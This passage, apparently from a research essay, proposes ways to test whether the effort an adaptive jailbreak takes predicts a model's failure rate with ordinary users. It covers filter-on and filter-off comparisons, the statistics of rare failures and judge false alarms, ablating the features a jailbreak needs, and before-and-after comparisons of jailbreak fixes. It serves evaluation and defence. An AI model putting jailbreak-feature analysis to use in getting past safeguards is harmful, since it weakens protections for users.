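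A direct study would cover many models and several domains. For each model in each domain, researchers would measure the effort an adaptive attack takes and the failure rate on a random sample of real conversations, once with the filters on and once with them off. If the two measures were correlated across models, and stayed correlated for models released later, a developer could use attack effort as a rough warning sign. The developer would need separate results for each domain, since a filter for biological requests could make attacks harder there without changing anything else.

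The second measurement is the difficult one. If one conversation in a million contains a failure, researchers need 100 million conversations to see about 100 failures. A judge that wrongly flags one safe conversation in 1,000 would also produce about 100,000 false alarms. People would have to check a random sample of the flagged conversations and some that the judge had passed.

Researchers could also start from a successful attack and remove its features one at a time to find which ones the failure requires, then count how often those features occur together in real conversations. Suppose an attack needs three features that appear in 1%, 1% and 0.1% of prompts. If they occur independently, one prompt in ten million has all three. If the two common ones are always present when the rare one is, one in a thousand does. Researchers therefore have to count the combination directly instead of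 multiplying the separate rates.

The most informative test would compare a system before and after its developer fixes a jailbreak. The developer can run both versions on the same saved sample of ordinary prompts, including some that had caused failures. If the fix also prevents many of the ordinary failures, they and the jailbreak had a common cause, and further attacks would be a good way to find more such failures. If it prevents none, the jailbreak was probably a separate weakness, and the effort the attack took did not indicate how the model behaves with ordinary users.
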